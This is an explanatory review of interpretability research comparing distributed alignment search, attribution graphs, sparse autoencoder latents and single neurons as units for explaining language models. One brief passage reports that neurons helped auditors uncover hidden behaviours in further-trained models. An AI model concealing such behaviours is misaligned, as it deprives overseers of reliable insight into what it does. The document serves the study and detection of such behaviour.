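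The reply is stronger on the factual recall experiment. There, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only the trivial hypothesis that the swap returns the source's answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

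The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. In the small network, patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises the output by 4, and patching along (0.71, −0.71, 0) lowers it by 4, so one could say that the first two hidden values carry the signal along two directions whose effects cancel. Wu and colleagues regard such cases as discoveries about distributed representations, not illusions. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it unlikely in language models, because almost every MLP block on the path of a signal would have to contain a pair of meaningful directions that cancel nearly perfectly. Their result with random weights supports their view, because the pair exists there even though the block has not been trained.

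Neither side wants to go back to patching only whole components. Wu and colleagues searched for the order of the names within single attention heads in layer 8, without success. Heads 6 and 10, the two most important, stayed below 20% even together, while a single direction across the output of the whole attention layer reached about 48%. The signal seems to be spread over many heads, so patching one head at a time would understate it.

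### Circuits made of latents

DAS needs a variable that someone has already named, but circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents don't. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses these latents as the nodes of a circuit in place of attention heads and neurons. Attribution patching can estimate a latent's importance just as it does a head's.

Smaller units make more selective changes possible. In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that a classifier uses and ablates those irrelevant to the task. For example, if a profession classifier also uses latents for gender, ablating those latents should help it classify people whose gender is unusual for their profession. Marks and colleagues also built an automatic pipeline that found thousands of circuits for behaviours nobody had specified in advance.

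Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders instead of autoencoders, because the connections between transcoder latents are simpler to calculate. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of a prompt lead to one output token:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onwards.
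2. Substitute these predictions for the real MLP blocks. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, add error terms that make up the difference between the predicted and real outputs. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling of the stream at their original values.
4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node adds to the next.
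5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, and group similar latents by hand.
6. Change the corresponding latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Without error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases. Adding error terms makes the match exact by construction, but only for the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses.

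### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million latents. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might rely on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

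The graph contains evidence of both. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas latents and this group together activate latents that promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before testing the graph on the original model.

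| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas latents | The Texas latents weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" latents | The latents that promote capitals weaken, while Texas hardly changes |
| Suppress the latents that promote capitals | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace the Texas latents with California latents | The model answers "Sacramento" |

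The California latents came from a matching prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps worked for other places, but sometimes required a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

The swap is good evidence that the model can use an intermediate representation of the state. But this example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

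Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. The graph traces this answer to latents that respond to text following "(B)", but not to anything that identifies 1945 as the right year. The model identifies the year through attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. In another case, the model refused a disguised request for malware, but the researchers couldn't trace why because nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were error terms. The graphs also omit inactive latents, although a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its latents for "can't answer".

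### What the perturbations test

Some predictions in an attribution graph are almost certain to succeed. Suppose latent A raises latent B, B raises latent C, and C raises the score of a token. The graph and the perturbation experiments both hold attention patterns fixed, which makes the edge from A to B a fixed weight, so suppressing A lowers B almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether C and the token respond as the graph predicts. In the Dallas example, the change of answer to Sacramento is therefore much better evidence than the weakening of the Texas latents.

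The researchers also had considerable freedom in how they ran these experiments. They often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changed too little. They usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that an effect exists, but the results are less informative about its size in normal use.

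In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's estimates, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore be reliable for neighbouring steps but much less reliable for a long chain.

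Even a striking result can be hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. Suppressing its latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Interference adds a further risk. In the 18-layer model, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join latents that are never active together, and Ameisen and colleagues found a significant share of them even among the largest positive weights. Such a connection has no effect in normal use, but if a researcher switches on the first latent in an unusual context, it can activate the second, much as patching along the diagonal activated an unused route in the small network.

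### Neurons, latents and learned directions compared

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four shared tasks and five models. In the part that tests methods for finding circuits, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best.

The benchmark's other part tests methods for locating a named variable inside a hidden vector. A method can select coordinates of the vector, sparse autoencoder latents, or directions learned by DAS. The benchmark then swaps the selected part between prompts and measures interchange intervention accuracy. DAS did best, and the latents did no better than the plain coordinates.

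DAS trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring, so its success is unsurprising. The result for latents is more informative, because latents and coordinates are both ready-made lists of units to choose from, and autoencoders were supposed to supply the better list. This result agrees with the poor results of latents in AxBench, and both concern only variables that someone has already named.

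### Controls for a claim about a direction

The simplest control is to push the vector equally far along random directions. If these pushes change the answer as often as a push along the feature's direction, the effect may come from general disruption rather than from the feature. Researchers also need to measure behaviour unrelated to the feature, because a push can have the intended effect and still disturb many other behaviours.

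Random directions are too weak a control for a direction found by a search. The search compares a vast number of candidates and keeps the most effective, so the direction it finds will nearly always beat a random one. A fairer control repeats the whole search where there is nothing to find, as Makelov and colleagues did when they gave the MLP block random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained network is weak evidence.

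Researchers should also test whether the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. The part of the direction that affects the output should vary with the feature on ordinary inputs. It also helps to identify which components write along the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write to the direction they studied in the residual stream. This direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive, whereas random directions would typically score about 0.03. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that later layers receive about a token position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

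Patching the whole layer is a useful comparison, but a null result is ambiguous because two real signals in the layer may cancel. Deleting the direction tests whether the model's output depends on it. This test revealed the false carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but it can also make a real direction look unnecessary when backup components compensate for its loss.

For attribution graphs, the most informative predictions concern effects at least two steps away from the change. If a researcher chooses the layers and the strength of the change before seeing the results, those predictions have a real chance of being wrong.

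## Can individual neurons be read after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and learned directions largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early.

In November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce reported that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron mattered and kept only the most important ones. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. In questions like the one about Dallas, they also found small groups of neurons that represented intermediate steps, such as the state that contains the city. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

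If neurons work as well as latents, researchers can study the network directly, without training a second one whose reconstruction leaves something out.

The debate that followed often treated three questions as one: whether people can describe what a neuron does, whether a few neurons are enough to produce a behaviour, and whether the residual stream is in superposition. The answers can differ. A hundred neurons could control the choice of verb even if nobody could describe what any of them does. Every neuron could also have a clear function even if the residual stream had too few dimensions to keep the neurons' outputs separate.

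### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped find the best-known polysemantic neurons. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that he and others misread those neurons.

One of these neurons is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, says Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, adds that fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

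The images that Olah and colleagues generated in 2020 showed no such common shape, which Cammarata now blames on their method. InceptionV1's training data include many cats and dogs, so a search for the strongest activation tends to add animal details. He repeated the search but constrained the generated images to activate the neuron much as real photographs do, and he also looked at what suppresses it.

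He similarly reinterprets the circuit that spread a car signal over "dog" neurons. Using gradients and ablations, he concluded that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Their output feeds later circuits for both cars and dogs. In 2020 he believed the network stored the car signal among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but he now says that nothing reads the combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

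The new reading of 4e:55 is easy to test because it predicts that the neuron will respond to things unrelated to cats or cars, such as flames. If the reading is right, it removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network. The mathematical results and the toy networks would be unaffected, since neither depended on that example.

Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He made ordinary improvements to the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable. The result shows that a network can work well without unreadable neurons, but he read the neurons of the improved network, not those of the original.

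Leiphone reports a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, but each covered a wider range of features. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata takes such results to mean that a network with too few neurons learns broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones in the same neuron.

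This is good evidence about that layer, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already found that networks merge features that occur together when they have too few dimensions to represent them separately, and that overlapping directions help mainly when features are sparse. Curves at various angles are common in photographs and often occur together. A stricter test would compress a layer that represents many rare and unrelated features, such as the names of people and places.

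### What counts as one job?

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron begins with one meaning during training and gains related meanings, which may lead to further ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone describes a neuron that began with yellow rapeseed flowers and spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

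Following neurons through training can show that the steps happened in this order, which is better evidence than a connection made up afterwards. But enough small steps can connect almost any two concepts. The history also doesn't show how later layers respond when the neuron activates. If those layers can't distinguish activations caused by flowers from those caused by broccoli, the neuron's signal is still ambiguous, even if each step in its development made sense.

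Based on preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models take two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second sum u, and compute

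activation = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) × u.

If g = 3, the gate is open and u determines the sign of the activation, which is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3, the same two values of u give only about −0.28 and 0.28. A neuron can therefore activate strongly in both directions, and the positive and negative activations may occur on different kinds of text.

The 90% figure depends on several judgements, as Cammarata says himself. It changes with the threshold for counting weak activations, the layer, and what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, which could count as one job or several. Related idioms in two languages could also count as one job or two.

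The audit's automated tool also erred in the other direction. It assigned unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic because it used only the earlier text, not the next word, which was often "boat". Cammarata judged that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small and he considered only strong activations. He included an overall figure partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

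The figure is therefore hard to compare with the 2023 audits, which found most neurons hard to describe. Those audits scored whole neurons, used other models and defined success differently, and Bricken and colleagues' rater was blinded. A blinded test of Cammarata's judgements could include random mixtures of neurons, to see how often people find one main job where there is none.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

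Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more systematically in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP blocks consist of many smaller blocks called experts. A learned router chooses a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues tried to avoid arguments about whether two meanings are related. They traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation of a neuron and which later neurons used its output, rather than comparing only the texts that activated it. They then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes", so two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron's circuits are similar on both.

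Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their method makes the question of whether a neuron is polysemantic more precise, but a researcher still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode.

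AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
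- A model wrote new text from the description. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest to pass. If a neuron responds to Colorado but not to other states, the description "US states" would still usually distinguish passages about Colorado from random text, even though it would wrongly predict a response to Ohio. The 2023 scoring had the same weakness. The simulation is more demanding because it requires the right values at the right tokens and measures their effect on the model. But it covers only strong activations, so it provides little evidence about the weak ones that make up most of a neuron's behaviour. If a text written from the description activates the neuron strongly, the description identifies something the neuron responds to, but the neuron might also respond to something else.

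The paper also uses random directions as a baseline. This control matters because annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found patterns for random directions as often as for single coordinates. A high score for neurons wouldn't show that they are special if random mixtures of neurons scored just as well.

All these results also depend on which text researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A neuron's rare mode matters little for average performance on ordinary text, but it could be crucial in an unusual situation.

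Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, makes this dependence explicit. He measured how neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter code model respond to parts of the Python language. For the word "for", he compared a neuron's response to the word in a loop with its response to the word elsewhere, such as in a comment, and divided the difference by the neuron's variation on ordinary code. He generated the prompts from a published list of properties, with each property as common as in real code, and did this twice to see how much the result changed.

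He also shuffled the labels to check whether a response remained when there should be none. Of 188 language constructs, 19 failed these checks. Changing how finely he defined a neuron's normal behaviour changed which neurons he identified. Wilam takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit, and his method finds the neurons for a given concept instead of counting a neuron's functions. But claims like the 90% figure would be easier to assess if they included the same information about prompts and noise.

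### What does a neuron write?

Researchers can also interpret a neuron by looking at the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream instead of at what activates it. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, interpreted neurons mainly this way.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it helps the model produce "John", the name that connects these otherwise unrelated topics. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only for negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

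Their finding that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases is evidence against one way of computing in superposition. In the earlier network that computed six ANDs with four neurons, every active neuron contributed to three answers at once, so a model that worked this way would normally produce mixed outputs. The finding is much weaker evidence against neurons being shared by features that rarely occur together.

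They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this holds generally, a label for an output vector remains useful at other layers, despite a common worry that each layer encodes information in its own way.

Facts were spread across more neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. If the same is true of language detection, the 6.9-billion-parameter model that barely depended on its French neuron may have had many other readable neurons that detected French.

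*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

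These are respectable results for units that need no extra training, especially since SAE latents often performed worse than simple methods at similar tasks. But a neuron can be useful for steering even if it has other functions, so practical success doesn't show that its description is complete.

### How many neurons does a model need?

In their most quoted result, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen for a token in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

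A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. In the formula above, two negative sums give a weak positive activation, which a strength cutoff would usually remove. Some weak activations may therefore matter more for reasoning than for predicting ordinary text.

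The result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit.

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

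| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

This is the strongest objection to the idea that sparsity makes large models easy to read, because nobody can follow 286,000 neurons on a single token by hand, however clear each one is. The comparison is somewhat stricter for larger models, because their loss is lower and a 2.9% rise is therefore smaller in absolute terms. If a small model's loss is 3 and a large model's is 2, their losses can rise by 0.087 and 0.058. This difference might account for part of the increase in the number of neurons, but probably not for a factor of twenty.

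The numbers are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 100 neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" is one narrow decision, while the 23-model study covers nearly everything a model needs to predict ordinary text. A few neurons can control one answer even when the complete prediction depends on hundreds of thousands. How much neurons simplify a model therefore depends on how much of its behaviour one wants to explain.

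The 92.2% figure also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't ablate. If we count those neurons, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. Both shares are still small, but they make the result less striking.

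### Does the router do the sorting?

A mixture-of-experts architecture may also make neurons easier to read. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared expert neurons with neurons in dense models, using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router chose fewer experts per token. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this sparsity pushes both neurons and whole experts towards single meanings.

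Another possible explanation is that the router makes the neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends only computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will activate only on code, whatever they compute.

inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the study grouped the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, neurons looked almost as selective.

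It isn't clear that the same is true of the model Tigges and colleagues studied, because its router depends much less on the token's identity and inneratom-ai had not yet repeated the test on it. The objection also doesn't apply directly to Cammarata's 90% figure, which comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models looked roughly similar in his audits, which is hard to reconcile with the consistent difference Herbst and colleagues found. The results may differ because one study measured probe accuracy and the other counted jobs.

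### What the critics dispute

Several well-known researchers thought the essay claimed too much. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he complained that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

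Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right because they refer to different quantities. Cammarata estimates how many neuron poles have one main job, while Hilton is talking about how much of a model's computation anyone can explain. A complete list of what each neuron does wouldn't explain how the neurons work together, and the list for a large language model has more than a million entries. The tests of descriptions also cover neurons one at a time, mostly when they are strongly active. None of these tests requires researchers to predict what a model will do from the descriptions of all its neurons.

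Potts's complaint was stronger before the companion paper appeared in November. Tigges and colleagues ran tests that could have failed, so the proposal is more than a hunch, at least in its claim that short descriptions predict strong activations. Their results are a weaker answer to his other point, because someone who has the labels still has to work out how hundreds of thousands of active neurons interact.

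Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far. *Media Monitor* reports that he said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it remained open how much combinations of neurons matter. That question is important because if a model represents a concept only through the joint pattern of many neurons, accurate labels for each of them might still leave the concept out. inneratom-ai has invited Goodfire to respond to the 23-model study and plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

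The two sides also disagree about SAE latents, the alternative to neurons. Leiphone says Cammarata found that latents responded to a range of inputs several times broader than neurons did, and suggests that the latents may be artefacts of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues' rater had found latents easier to interpret than neurons, but in a tiny one-layer model, so each result could be true of the networks that side studied. There are real reasons to doubt that SAEs recover a network's own features, but they aren't enough to show that neurons are the right unit.

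### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

Some of the confusion comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing, a mistake that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* was written to correct. Showing that neurons each represent a single feature removes something that superposition was supposed to explain, but it doesn't rule out a layer representing more features than it has dimensions.

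If a neuron's positive activations mean "Colorado" and its negative ones mean "past tense", it would score perfectly in Cammarata's audit because each pole represents one feature. Yet two unrelated features share one dimension in opposite directions, which is the simplest kind of superposition. If 90% of poles each represented a single, unrelated feature, a layer would represent about 1.8 features per neuron. The V-shape neuron's poles, by contrast, are related, because its negative side responds to round things, a natural opposite of V shapes. Researchers would have to check how often a neuron's two poles are related to find out which case is typical.

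The evidence from InceptionV1 doesn't bear directly on the residual stream, because that network doesn't have one. In transformers, clean neurons would even strengthen the case for superposition in the stream, as Linsefors's argument suggests. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons write to a stream with 5,376 dimensions, or roughly 250 neurons per dimension. Many neurons surely write the same thing, as several might for "John". But unless each concept has about 250 neurons on average, there are more concepts than perpendicular directions. The stream needn't contain all the concepts at once, though.

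A commenter on *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* similarly distinguishes the claim that neurons don't each do a single thing from the claim that a layer has many more features than dimensions. The commenter argues that if features are sparse, a well-trained model would be inefficient if it didn't use some form of superposition, and finds it more surprising that neurons align with interesting features at all.

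Direct evidence about the residual stream has to come from studying its directions, as Liu and colleagues did when they measured overlaps between output tokens, or from studying the interference those overlaps cause. Auditing neurons can't replace these measurements, because even if every neuron had an accurate label, adding one neuron's output vector to the stream could still change how later layers read many other features.
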